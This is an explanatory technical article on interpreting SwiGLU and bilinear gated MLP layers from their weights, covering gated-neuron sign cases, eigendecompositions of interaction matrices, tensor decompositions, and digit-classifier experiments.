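# Interpreting SwiGLU and bilinear gated MLP layers from their weights

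## What a gated MLP layer computes

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of the weights in a typical model, transform each token's vector separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, long treated the MLP layer as a block they could not decompose, because the nonlinear function inside it obscures how its weights affect its output.

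Most open-weight language models now use a gated version of this layer. Each unit, or neuron, computes two weighted sums of the same input and multiplies them, usually after passing one through a nonlinear function. Products are easier to handle algebraically than most nonlinear functions, which has encouraged researchers to try to understand the layer from its weight matrices, running little or no text through the model.

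### The residual stream and the two-matrix MLP

Every attention and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector kept for each token. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by an unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every possible next token. A layer can make "review" more likely as the next word by adding a vector that points along the direction for "review". Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, call a direction present in a vector when the dot product of the two is well above zero. A neuron can detect a direction that is present in the stream in this sense.

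In the common pre-norm design, a normalisation step rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before it enters the MLP layer. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries; the older LayerNorm also subtracts their mean. Both then multiply each channel by a learned gain. Someone reading the weights can multiply the gains into the matrices that come next, but the rescaling is harder to remove because it depends on the whole vector. Because of the rescaling, doubling the residual stream leaves the MLP layer's output unchanged. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) keeps the normalisation's derivative as a separate factor when computing how a pre-norm MLP's output responds to a small change in the stream. From here on, x stands for the normalised vector.

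The MLP layer of GPT-2 and similar older models has two weight matrices:

W_out GELU(W_in x)

W_in turns x into one number per neuron, GELU acts on each number separately, and W_out turns the results back into a vector as wide as the stream. GELU(z) is z times Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It is a smoothed version of ReLU, the function max(0, z). It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. A single neuron with input vector w and output vector d adds GELU(w·x) d to the stream. Its activation depends only on w·x and rises with it, apart from a shallow dip below zero when w·x is negative.

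### Two readings per neuron

A gated layer has three matrices:

W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). Row i of W_gate is neuron i's gate vector g, row i of W_up is its up vector u, and column i of W_down is its down vector d. The neuron takes a gate reading g·x and an up reading u·x, and adds this vector to the residual stream:

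SiLU(g·x) · (u·x) · d

The coefficient of d is the neuron's activation. Gerstner and Schütze call u the linear input vector and d the output vector, while Oh and colleagues use the terms "reader" and "writer".

The layer's output is the sum of these contributions, and no neuron's activation depends on another neuron in the same layer. A neuron's three vectors are linked only by their shared index i, so applying the same permutation to the rows of W_gate, the rows of W_up and the columns of W_down leaves the layer's function unchanged. Permuting the columns of W_down alone changes the function, although, as Oh and colleagues point out, it preserves every statistic computed from a single matrix (norms, singular values, histograms). Some of what the layer learned in training can therefore be found only by examining each neuron's vectors together.

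With SiLU written out, the neuron's activation is sigmoid(g·x) · (g·x) · (u·x). The last two factors are a product of two linear readings, and the sigmoid scales that product by a fraction between 0 and 1. The fraction is 88 percent when the gate reading g·x is 2, about half when it is near 0, 27 percent at −1, and under 1 percent at −5.

### From GLU to SwiGLU

*Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the gated linear unit (GLU) in a convolutional language model, which computes each position's representation from a limited window of preceding words. The GLU multiplies one linear projection of the input by the sigmoid of another. The sigmoid is between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the first projection but not change its sign. Dauphin and colleagues argued that gradients pass through the GLU better than through a gate modelled on LSTM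 recurrent networks, which multiplies the tanh of one projection by the sigmoid of the other. Both terms in the LSTM-style gate's derivative contain a slope, of tanh or of the sigmoid, that shrinks the gradient as layers are stacked. The GLU has no tanh, so one term in its derivative is just the gradient of the linear projection times the gate. When the gate is open, this term passes the gradient through almost undiminished, and Dauphin and colleagues compared it to a multiplicative skip connection.

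Dauphin et al. also suggested leaving out the sigmoid. According to *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), they called the result a "bilinear" layer and credited it to a 2007 paper by Mnih and Hinton. Shazeer applied this family of layers to the transformer by replacing the MLP layer's first matrix and activation function with a gated product. He also dropped the bias terms and tried several functions on the gate.

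| Layer | Activation of one neuron | Effect of a negative gate reading |
|---|---|---|
| GLU | sigmoid(g·x) · (u·x) | weakens the up reading, keeps its sign |
| ReGLU | max(0, g·x) · (u·x) | switches the neuron off |
| GeGLU | GELU(g·x) · (u·x) | reverses the sign, weakly |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(g·x) · (u·x) | reverses the sign, weakly |
| Bilinear | (g·x) · (u·x) | reverses the sign at full strength |

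The "Swi" in SwiGLU comes from Swish, the function z · sigmoid(βz), where β adjusts the sharpness. SiLU is Swish with β = 1. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that modern transformers usually fix β at 1, and proposes varying it.

A third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep comparisons fair. In his test model, with a residual stream 768 wide, the ordinary layers had 3,072 neurons and the gated ones 2,048, so both kinds had about 4.7 million weights per layer. The gated variants predicted held-out text better than the ReLU and GELU layers. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

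SwiGLU is now the usual choice. Of the twelve models Gerstner and Schütze examined, the Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen2.5 and Yi models use SwiGLU, and the two Gemma models use GeGLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) adds the dense Qwen3 models to the SwiGLU group and T5-v1.1 to the GeGLU group. None of these families uses bilinear layers. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained their own models to study bilinear layers in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*.

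### The four sign combinations

The sigmoid factor is never negative, so a SwiGLU neuron's activation always has the sign of the plain product (g·x)(u·x). That leaves four cases. Take a neuron whose gate reading is 2 or −1 and whose up reading is 1.5 or −1.5:

| Gate reading | Up reading | SiLU(gate reading) | Activation | What the neuron does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.64 | adds 2.64 d |
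| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 | subtracts 2.64 d |
| −1 | 1.5 | −0.27 | −0.40 | subtracts 0.40 d |
| −1 | −1.5 | −0.27 | 0.40 | adds 0.40 d |

When the gate reading is positive, the sign of the up reading determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its down vector d, and it can do either equally strongly. When the gate reading is negative, the signs reverse and the effect is much weaker. A GELU neuron has only one reading. It adds 1.95 d when that reading is 2, subtracts 0.16 d when it is −1, and never subtracts more than about 0.17 d. An ungated neuron can therefore be described fairly well by what makes it fire and what it then adds, but for a gated neuron that description covers only one of the four sign combinations of the gate and up readings.

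SiLU has a minimum of about −0.278, at z ≈ −1.278. Its derivative, sigmoid(z) · (1 + z(1 − sigmoid(z))), is zero where z = −1 − e^z, and substituting this into SiLU gives −e^z, which equals z + 1. The gate reading of −1 in the table is therefore close to the minimum. As z decreases further, SiLU rises back towards zero; for example, SiLU(−5) is about −0.03 and SiLU(−10) is about −0.0005. A neuron with a strongly negative gate reading is therefore effectively closed, while one with a mildly negative reading still passes up to 0.278 times its up reading, with the sign reversed.

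Many analyses round this dip to zero and treat SiLU or GELU as a ReLU, which can hide what a neuron does. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that records how often each sign combination occurs for each neuron of OLMo-7B, on about 20 million tokens of text, and which passages produce the strongest activations within each combination. It gives the example of neuron 31.9634 (number 9634 in the last layer), whose down vector is close to the unembedding direction for "again" and whose gate and up vectors point roughly the opposite way. When "again" is a plausible next word, for instance after "once", both readings tend to be negative. SiLU then turns the gate reading into a small negative number, its product with the negative up reading is positive, and the neuron adds more of the "again" direction to a stream that already pointed partly that way.

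This combination occurs on 17 percent of tokens, and its strongest examples are the only ones with an obvious connection to "again". Its activations reach at most 1.58, against extremes of 3.48 and −5.12 for the neuron as a whole, so a tool that stored only the largest activations would have missed it. The dip matters in this neuron because the up reading is large. SiLU contributes a factor of at most 0.278 here, so an activation of 1.58 takes an up reading of about −5.7 or lower. Gerstner and Schütze found the case among neurons they had selected as easy to interpret, and they left ablation (switching neurons off and measuring the damage) to later work. The example shows that negative SiLU values can take part in a sensible computation, but not how often they do.

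### A symmetry in the weights

Replace u by −u and d by −d. The up reading changes sign, the down vector changes sign, and the two minus signs cancel:

SiLU(g·x) · (−u·x) · (−d) = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x) · d

Negating both the up vector u and the down vector d leaves the neuron's output unchanged on every input. Whether training arrives at (u, d) or (−u, −d) is arbitrary, so the statement "this neuron's activation is usually positive" is meaningless until we choose an orientation. The signs of the cosines between the gate and down vectors and between the gate and up vectors also depend on this choice. The cosine between the up and down vectors keeps its sign because both vectors flip. Rescaling the vectors can also leave the output unchanged, for example if we multiply u by 3 and divide d by 3.

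The gate vector has no such freedom, because SiLU(−z) is not −SiLU(z). Flipping g turns open gates into nearly closed ones.

Two published descriptions of neuron 31.9634 illustrate the symmetry. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe its down vector as pointing away from "again" and report a cosine of −0.72 between its gate and up vectors. In the GLUScope paper, the down vector points towards "again", and the gate and up vectors are similar. The signs of u and d are both flipped between the two descriptions, so the neuron's effect on the residual stream is the same. A reader who missed the sign flip and compared the papers' "positive activations" would conclude that the papers contradict each other.

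### Polysemantic neurons, autoencoders and transcoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it stores them along directions that are not quite perpendicular. Each feature then spreads over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features. Deleting a neuron to remove one feature therefore damages others, which is why *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes changing a neuron's output vector instead of zeroing its activation. Gated neurons add a further complication, since a single neuron can play different roles under different sign combinations.

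Researchers most often deal with polysemantic neurons by training a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's activation vectors. The encoder turns a vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the dictionary directions that correspond to the nonzero numbers. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many directions, in the hope that each direction will correspond to one feature. Gerstner and Schütze cite several studies from 2025 in which SAEs did not always beat simpler methods. Pearce and colleagues object that a dictionary shows which features are present in a vector but not how the layer computed them.

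A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input, which makes it a wide, sparse substitute for the layer. Researchers can use it to trace which output features depend on which input directions. However, they are then studying the substitute, which matches the original layer only approximately and only on the kind of text used in training. Each transcoder feature also usually depends on a single input direction, so several features are needed to reproduce what a gated neuron does with one multiplication.

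### Why read weights

The weights are the same whatever text the model is processing, so a weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two appear. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls weights the natural parts of a global description for this reason. Reading weights also covers all neurons, including those that a given dataset rarely activates, and takes little compute. Collecting GLUScope's activation records for one model took about five days on a single A100 GPU, while the cosines between gate, up and down vectors can be computed without running the model on any text.

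Superposition makes a neuron hard to interpret from its weights, because its three vectors mix many features. The weights also don't show which inputs the neuron receives. For neuron 31.9634, the gate and up vectors are similar in GLUScope's orientation, so Gerstner and Schütze expected the two readings to have the same sign most of the time. On actual text, however, the gate reading was positive and the up reading negative for 67.7 percent of tokens.

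The algebra of the neuron explains why gated layers are more exposed to this problem than ungated ones. The gradient of a GELU neuron's activation is GELU′(w·x) w, which always lies along w, and in the GELU models that Oh and colleagues trained, the slope in front of w is positive on average for nearly every neuron. The weights alone then give the direction that the neuron responds to. For a SwiGLU neuron the gradient has two terms:

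SiLU′(g·x) (u·x) g + SiLU(g·x) u

The coefficient of u has the same sign as the gate reading. If the gate reading is slightly below zero on most tokens, the second term points on average along −u, and comparing u with d gives the wrong sign for the neuron's typical effect. For this reason, Oh and colleagues report ungated models first and treat gated ones separately.

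## The algebra of a bilinear layer

A bilinear layer applies no activation function to the gate, so its neuron i adds (g_i·x)(u_i·x) d_i to the residual stream. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, showed that such a layer, though nonlinear, can be written using only linear operations and a third-order tensor (an array of numbers with three axes). The results below need only the weights and hold exactly for every input to a bilinear layer, but only approximately for SwiGLU, because its sigmoid factor changes with the input.

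Sharkey's case for bilinear layers starts by comparing them with ReLU layers. A ReLU layer's activations are Wx multiplied, entry by entry, by a vector m(x) that is 1 where Wx is positive and 0 elsewhere. For another activation function σ, m(x) is σ(Wx) divided entry by entry by Wx. Explaining the layer's output requires explaining m(x), but the only general way to compute m(x) is to apply the nonlinear function first, so the explanation is circular. In a bilinear layer, the multiplying vector is W_gate x, which is linear in the input.

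As a result, features in the input interact only in pairs. Suppose x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are feature directions and a₁ and a₂ are their strengths. Multiplying out one neuron's activation gives

(g·x)(u·x) = a₁² (g·f₁)(u·f₁) + a₂² (g·f₂)(u·f₂) + a₁a₂ [(g·f₁)(u·f₂) + (g·f₂)(u·f₁)]

Once we know the feature directions, the weights determine every dot product on the right, and only the strengths depend on the input. With 30 active features, the sum has 465 terms (30 squares and 435 pairs). A 31st feature adds 31 terms and doesn't change the others. In a ReLU or GELU layer, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once, which no sum over pairs can reproduce.

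### One neuron as a matrix

Write x' for the transpose of x. Then g·x = x'g and u·x = u'x, so

(g·x)(u·x) = x'(gu')x

The matrix gu' has g_j u_k in row j and column k, and this entry multiplies x_j x_k in the activation. For example, if the stream has two channels and the weights are g = (2, 0) and u = (3, 4), the rows of gu' are (6, 8) and (0, 0). For x = (1, 1), the readings g'x and u'x are 2 and 7, so the activation is 14. This equals the sum of the matrix entries because every x_j x_k is 1.

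Part of this matrix has no effect on the output. Since x₁x₂ = x₂x₁, only the sum of the two off-diagonal entries counts, and we could replace 8 and 0 by 4 and 4. More generally, any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part (M + M')/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (M − M')/2, for which A' = −A. The number x'Ax equals its own transpose, x'A'x, which is −x'Ax, so it must be zero. The neuron therefore depends only on the symmetric matrix

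S = (gu' + ug')/2

with rows (6, 4) and (4, 0) in the example. Swapping g and u does not change S, so a bilinear layer has no real distinction between gate and up vectors.

The function f(x) = x'Sx uniquely determines the symmetric part S. If e_j is the vector with 1 in channel j and 0 elsewhere, then f(e_j) is the diagonal entry S_jj, and f(e_j + e_k) − f(e_j) − f(e_k) is 2S_jk. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) uses the general form of this fact, which covers polynomials of any degree, to test from the weights whether two networks compute the same function. Two bilinear layers can have quite different gate and up matrices and still agree on every input, so comparing the raw matrices can mislead.

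### The two eigenvectors of a neuron

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. By the spectral theorem, a real symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. For a single neuron we can find them by hand. Let ĝ and û be the gate and up vectors scaled to length 1, and let c be their cosine. Multiplying out gives

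S(ĝ + û) = |g||u| (c + 1)/2 · (ĝ + û)

S(ĝ − û) = |g||u| (c − 1)/2 · (ĝ − û)

Because |g||u|c = g·u, the eigenvalues are (g·u + |g||u|)/2 and (g·u − |g||u|)/2. Every direction perpendicular to both g and u has eigenvalue zero. So a neuron has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, however wide the stream is. If it has two, one is positive and the other is negative.

In the example, g·u = 6 and |g||u| = 2 × 5 = 10, so the eigenvalues are 8 and −2. The unit vectors are ĝ = (1, 0) and û = (0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (1.6, 0.8) and their difference is (0.4, −0.8). Scaling these to length 1 gives v₊ = (2, 1)/√5 and v₋ = (1, −2)/√5. The activation is 8(v₊·x)² − 2(v₋·x)².

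| Input x | Gate reading | Up reading | 8(v₊·x)² | −2(v₋·x)² | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 7 | 14.4 | −0.4 | 14 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | −7 | 14.4 | −0.4 | 14 |
| (1, −2) | 2 | −5 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| (4, −3) | 8 | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 |

This is the identity 4ab = (a + b)² − (a − b)², applied to the two readings after rescaling. The cosine between g and u determines the relative weights of the two squares. When the cosine is 1, the negative eigenvalue vanishes and the neuron squares one reading. When it is 0, the eigenvalues are equal in size and opposite in sign, and the neuron behaves like an AND gate for features with nonnegative strengths. For example, with g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the activation is x₁x₂. An input in channel 1 alone contributes equally to both squares, which cancel, so the activation is nonzero only when both channels have input.

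An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, because if v is an eigenvector then so is −v, and (−v·x)² = (v·x)². The eigenvalue's sign does matter, since it determines whether the term adds or subtracts. Squaring also means that x and −x give the same activation, as the first two rows of the table show. Pearce and colleagues compare this behaviour to an XOR gate. An input that overlaps with only the positive or only the negative entries of v produces a large square, but if it overlaps with both, their contributions cancel in the dot product. Interpreting an eigenvector therefore requires looking at both its positive and its negative entries.

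The sign symmetry of gated neurons flips u and d together, which changes the example's eigenvalues from 8 and −2 to −8 and 2. A positive eigenvalue of a single neuron means that the neuron adds d, so we can interpret the sign only if we know which way d points.

### From neurons to the layer

Collecting the coefficients of x_j x_l in output channel k, over all neurons, gives the layer's tensor:

B_kjl = Σ_i d_ik g_ij u_il

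Here d_ik is the entry of neuron i's down vector in channel k, and similarly for g and u. Sharkey's version leaves out the down projection and has one slice per neuron, with entries g_ij u_il. Pearce and colleagues usually multiply in the down projection, so the first axis runs over residual stream channels.

The tensor is much larger than the weights that define it. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, work out its size for a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-3-8B, whose stream is 4,096 channels wide. If its MLP layers were bilinear, each tensor would have about 69 billion entries, whereas the three weight matrices together have 176 million. Fortunately, most analyses never need to build the tensor. Choose a direction r in the output space, such as the unembedding direction for "review". The layer's output along r is

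Σ_i (r·d_i)(g_i·x)(u_i·x) = x'Qx, where Q = Σ_i (r·d_i)(g_i u_i' + u_i g_i')/2

Q is the interaction matrix for r. It is the sum of the neurons' symmetric matrices, each weighted by how far the neuron's down vector points along r, and at this width it has about 17 million entries. Its eigenvectors v_m and eigenvalues λ_m give

x'Qx = Σ_m λ_m (v_m·x)²

A sum over 14,336 neurons becomes a sum of at most 4,096 squares, with no cross terms between eigenvectors. Terms with positive eigenvalues can only push the output towards r, and those with negative eigenvalues can only push it away. The sign of an eigenvalue now has a fixed meaning because r is fixed and sign flips of u and d cancel inside Q.

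Keeping the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the rank-k matrix whose entries are closest to those of Q. But an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue contributes little if real inputs rarely lie along it. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) instead ordered some of their eigenvectors by average activation on a dataset. This favours directions that inputs contain, but makes the ordering depend on the data.

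Sharkey also used the pairwise structure to trace contributions from earlier parts of a model. In a one-layer transformer, the vector entering the MLP layer is the token's embedding plus one contribution from each attention head. Substituting this sum into both readings splits the layer's output into one term for each pair of contributions: embedding with embedding, embedding with head, and head with head. With 12 heads there are 13 contributions and 91 pairs, counting each contribution paired with itself. This extends Elhage and colleagues' (2021) framework for transformers without MLP layers. The expansion leaves out normalisation and treats the attention patterns as given, because the softmax that produces them is not a polynomial.

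### Choosing a method by what is already known

Pearce and colleagues choose the method of analysis based on which features a researcher already has. With features for both input and output, the researcher can rewrite the tensor in feature coordinates. For an output direction with interaction matrix Q, the interaction between input features f_b and f_c is f_b'Qf_c. If their activations are a_b and a_c, a pair of different features contributes 2a_b a_c f_b'Qf_c to x'Qx, because the pair appears once in each order, and a feature paired with itself contributes a_b² f_b'Qf_b. If the features come from SAEs, the output direction should be the output SAE's encoder direction, since the encoder computes the feature's activation from the layer's output. Summing the contributions and applying the encoder's ReLU then gives that activation. The interactions are exact, but the predicted activation is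 approximate because an SAE reconstructs the input with some error. Training the SAEs also requires data, although computing the interactions does not.

A researcher who knows only which outputs matter can compute the eigenvectors of Q for each output direction. That direction may be an unembedding direction, an SAE feature, a vector that a later layer reads, or a difference between directions. For example, in *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues subtracted the average unembedding direction of nine other verbs from that of "swim", which removed much of the grammatical information that verbs share. In deep models, they use SAE features instead, because unembedding directions capture only a layer's direct effect on the next-token scores.

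Without any features, one can look for the output directions along which the layer's weights are largest. Sharkey suggested the higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD), which extends the singular value decomposition (SVD) of a matrix to tensors. Pearce and colleagues use its simplest version. They flatten the two input axes into one, which turns the tensor into a matrix with a row for each output channel and a column for each pair of input channels, and take the ordinary SVD:

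B = Σ_s σ_s r_s ⊗ Q_s

Each term pairs an output direction r_s with an interaction matrix Q_s, and the singular value σ_s measures the term's size. The eigenvectors of Q_s show which input directions drive the output along r_s. Tarasov and colleagues call this a Tucker-1 decomposition, which compresses a single axis.

Tarasov and colleagues give 69 billion entries as the cost of analysing the tensor directly. The one-axis version can avoid that cost. Define, for each pair of neurons i and j,

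K_ij = ½ [(g_i·g_j)(u_i·u_j) + (g_i·u_j)(u_i·g_j)]

K_ij is the sum of the entrywise products of the symmetric matrices of neurons i and j. For the example neuron, K_ii = ½(4 × 25 + 36) = 68, which equals 6² + 4² + 4² + 0². The output directions r_s are the eigenvectors of W_down K W_down', and the eigenvalues are the squares of the σ_s. This matrix is only as wide as the residual stream. The formula for Q then gives the interaction matrix for each r_s. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the same combination of dot products to compare two bilinear layers without building either layer's tensor.

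The SVD finds perpendicular output directions. A canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition instead writes the tensor as a sum of products of three vectors. As Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out, the layer already has this form, with one term d_i ⊗ g_i ⊗ u_i per neuron. Tarasov and colleagues cite a theorem by Kruskal, which guarantees that this is the only decomposition with R terms, one for each of R neurons, if the k-ranks of the three weight matrices add up to at least 2R + 2. (The k-rank is the largest number k such that any k of the neurons' vectors are linearly independent.) No k-rank can exceed the width of the stream, so at a width of 4,096 the condition can hold for at most 6,143 neurons, and LLaMA-3-8B has 14,336 per layer. Kruskal's theorem therefore gives no guarantee at realistic sizes, though the neurons could still be the only decomposition of that length, because the condition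 is sufficient but not necessary. A shorter CP decomposition is also hard to find, because computing the smallest number of terms is NP-hard and a best approximation with a fixed number of terms may not exist.

### Biases

If the two readings have biases b and c, the activation is (g·x + b)(u·x + c). Append a constant coordinate to the input, so that x̃ = (x, 1), and append each bias to its own vector, so that g̃ = (g, b) and ũ = (u, c). Then g̃·x̃ = g·x + b and ũ·x̃ = u·x + c, and the activation is again a product of two linear readings. The general formula that Pearce and colleagues print in their main text appends the second bias to both weight matrices, which is a slip; the first matrix needs the first bias. Multiplying out gives

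(g·x)(u·x) + c(g·x) + b(u·x) + bc

The biases add a linear term as well as a constant. The symmetric matrix gains one row and one column, with (cg + bu)/2 in the new off-diagonal positions and bc in the corner. With the example's vectors, b = 1 and c = −1, the three rows are (6, 4, 0.5), (4, 0, 2) and (0.5, 2, −1). For x = (1, 1), the readings with biases included are 3 and 6. Their product is 18, which is also the sum of the matrix's nine entries.

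Each eigenvector of the larger matrix has a component t along the constant coordinate, so its term becomes λ(v·x + t)². Flipping the signs of v and t together still leaves the term unchanged, but x and −x can now give different outputs. A bilinear layer without biases cannot represent a function that is linear in a single feature and can only approximate it with a quadratic one. Pearce and colleagues found that this limitation mattered for some toy tasks but not for more realistic ones, and left biases out of most of their models.

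### Limits of the algebra

The eigenvectors of Q are perpendicular by construction, whether or not the layer's features are. Suppose the output along r is (f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)², with f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then Q has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, and its eigenvectors lie along (2, 1) and (1, −2), the directions of the sum and difference of the two features. The eigendecomposition gives the right output on every input, but neither eigenvector is one of the features. Q has at most one eigenvector per channel, so we should expect such blends under superposition.

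Features that never occur together can also share an eigenvector because they never interfere with each other. *Weight-based Decomposition* illustrates this with a hypothetical dataset of images in which each digit occupies only one quadrant. A single eigenvector could then hold four unrelated patterns, one per quadrant. Pearce and colleagues expect language to make such mixing more likely, because only a few of the many possible tokens appear in any one context. They suggest combining eigenvectors with dictionary learning.

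Each output direction also has its own set of eigenvectors. The eigenvectors for "review" are perpendicular to one another, but they can overlap with those for "again", and in general no single basis diagonalises both interaction matrices. The whole tensor can be rebuilt from the interaction matrices of a full set of output directions. If those directions overlap, the rebuild must use the pseudo-inverse of the matrix that holds them to correct for double counting. At a width of 4,096, a full set has 4,096 output directions with up to 4,096 eigenvectors each, or up to about 17 million in total. Eigenvectors simplify the layer only when a few output directions matter and a few eigenvalues dominate for each.

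The tensor acts on the vector x after normalisation. In a layer without biases, RMSNorm divides every quadratic term by ρ², where ρ is the root mean square of the stream vector. The relative sizes of the terms on a given token therefore stay the same, but the output is no longer a quadratic function of the stream. In a layer with biases, RMSNorm divides the linear terms by ρ and leaves the constant term unchanged, so the relative sizes change too. Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by changing the model. Pearce and colleagues removed normalisation from the one-layer language model in *Weight-based Decomposition*, and doing so made no difference to validation loss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalise once, just before the unembedding, dividing the whole sequence by one number computed from the first token's vector.

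Stacking layers raises the degree of the polynomial. One bilinear layer is quadratic in its input, and two have degree 4. A stack of 32, the depth of LLaMA-3-8B, would have degree 2³², about 4.3 billion, even without attention. The eigendecomposition can be extended backward from the last layer by using each eigenvector as an output direction for the layer before. In a model made only of bilinear layers, this produces a tree that reproduces the computation exactly. However, the projection onto an upper eigenvector is then a sum of squares, and squaring that sum brings back the cross terms that the decomposition removed within one layer. The number of eigenvectors at the bottom grows as the width raised to the number of layers, so a two-layer model of width 300 already has up to 90,000 for each output. Pearce and colleagues think the method is unlikely to be useful by itself for very large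 models or models with attention. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid this growth by keeping a separate tensor for each layer and passing only a matrix of inner products from one layer to the next. They can then compute how similar two deep networks are, but they don't get a list of input directions to interpret.

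## Experiments on models trained with bilinear layers

An interaction matrix has an exact eigendecomposition even if its weights are random. The decomposition helps a researcher only if training leaves a few large eigenvalues and their eigenvectors correspond to something recognisable. Pearce and colleagues checked both conditions on models they had trained with bilinear layers. They began with image classifiers because they could view each eigenvector as a picture.

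### Digits and clothing

The classifiers have a linear embedding of the pixels, one bilinear layer and a linear head with one direction per class. They were trained on MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which shows ten types of clothing. For each class, Pearce and colleagues used the head's direction as the output direction r, computed the interaction matrix for r and found its eigenvectors. Because the embedding E is linear, v·(Ex) equals (E'v)·x, so each eigenvector v corresponds to an image E'v with one weight per pixel.

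In a model with 512 eigenvalues per digit, only a small fraction were large enough to matter. The top positive eigenvector for a digit showed either a typical curve segment or a rough image of the whole digit. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke at two positions, and the next two matched the bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors were harder to describe, but they generally matched strokes that would turn the digit into another one, such as a 4 into a 9.

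On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors were edge detectors, such as one for the gap between trouser legs. Their weights were positive on one side of the edge and negative on the other, so they responded to contrast in either direction.

The top positive eigenvector can mislead when read alone. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues found that the three images with the highest activation on the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so they expected it to cancel this effect. In the later paper, they traced how the model classified a badly drawn 5. The positive terms were about equal for 5, 6 and 8, and the model chose 5 because the negative terms suppressed it least.

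Truncation tests whether the small eigenvalues matter. In a model of width 300, keeping only the ten largest eigenvalues per digit lowered validation accuracy by less than 1 percent. This is stronger evidence than the pictures because it comes from changing the model and measuring the effect.

The eigenvectors were also fairly stable across training runs. Pearce and colleagues trained five models of each size and compared their top eigenvectors in order. The cosine similarities were between 0.8 and 0.9, and were generally higher for larger models. In the earlier paper, they instead matched each eigenvector of a 300-wide model to the most similar one in another model. Similarities were about 0.9 for the top five or so when the other model had the same width, but 0.5 to 0.6 when it was only 30 wide.

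### What noise does to the pictures

Without regularisation, the eigenvectors had large weights on pixels near the border of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Pearce and colleagues interpreted these weights as overfitting to a few unusual images. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs during training removed the border weights and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made little difference.

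In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues added noise to the input of every layer, which raised validation accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 percent. Adding weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the pictures clearer still but brought accuracy back to its original level. So two models can be equally accurate even if a person can read the weights of only one. The clear pictures result partly from this training method, and a model trained without such noise may not yield them.

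The main text of the 2024 ICLR submission associates more noise with fewer large eigenvalues, but measurements in an appendix show the opposite. The appendix estimates the number of important eigenvalues by squaring the sum of their absolute values and dividing by the sum of their squares. The result equals k when k eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. By this measure, noise increased the number of important eigenvalues and weight decay reduced it, though noise did make each eigenvector depend on fewer pixels. The appendix is more reliable on this point because its measurements cover a range of noise levels.

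As a causal check, Pearce and colleagues built input masks from the eigenvectors without running the model. Adding a mask made from an eigenvector for the digit 3 caused the model to make more errors, and to misclassify more inputs as 3, than adding the same mask with its pixels shuffled.

### A classifier with a known rule

A digit classifier has no official list of features to check the eigenvectors against, so Pearce and colleagues turned to an interpretability challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. Its classifier labels an MNIST image "true" if the image closely resembles a target image (a particular handwritten 1) or the target's complement (the same image with light and dark swapped), and "false" otherwise. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had already worked out the rule for Casper's original network, using several methods, the original dataset and a hint.

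The eigendecomposition does not apply to the original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier on the same task. They used the "true" direction minus the "false" direction as r. One positive eigenvalue was large and the others were close to zero. The top eigenvector had weights of one sign on the target's strokes and the opposite sign on the background. An input like the target has a large positive dot product with this eigenvector, an input like the complement has a large negative one, and squaring makes both count towards "true".

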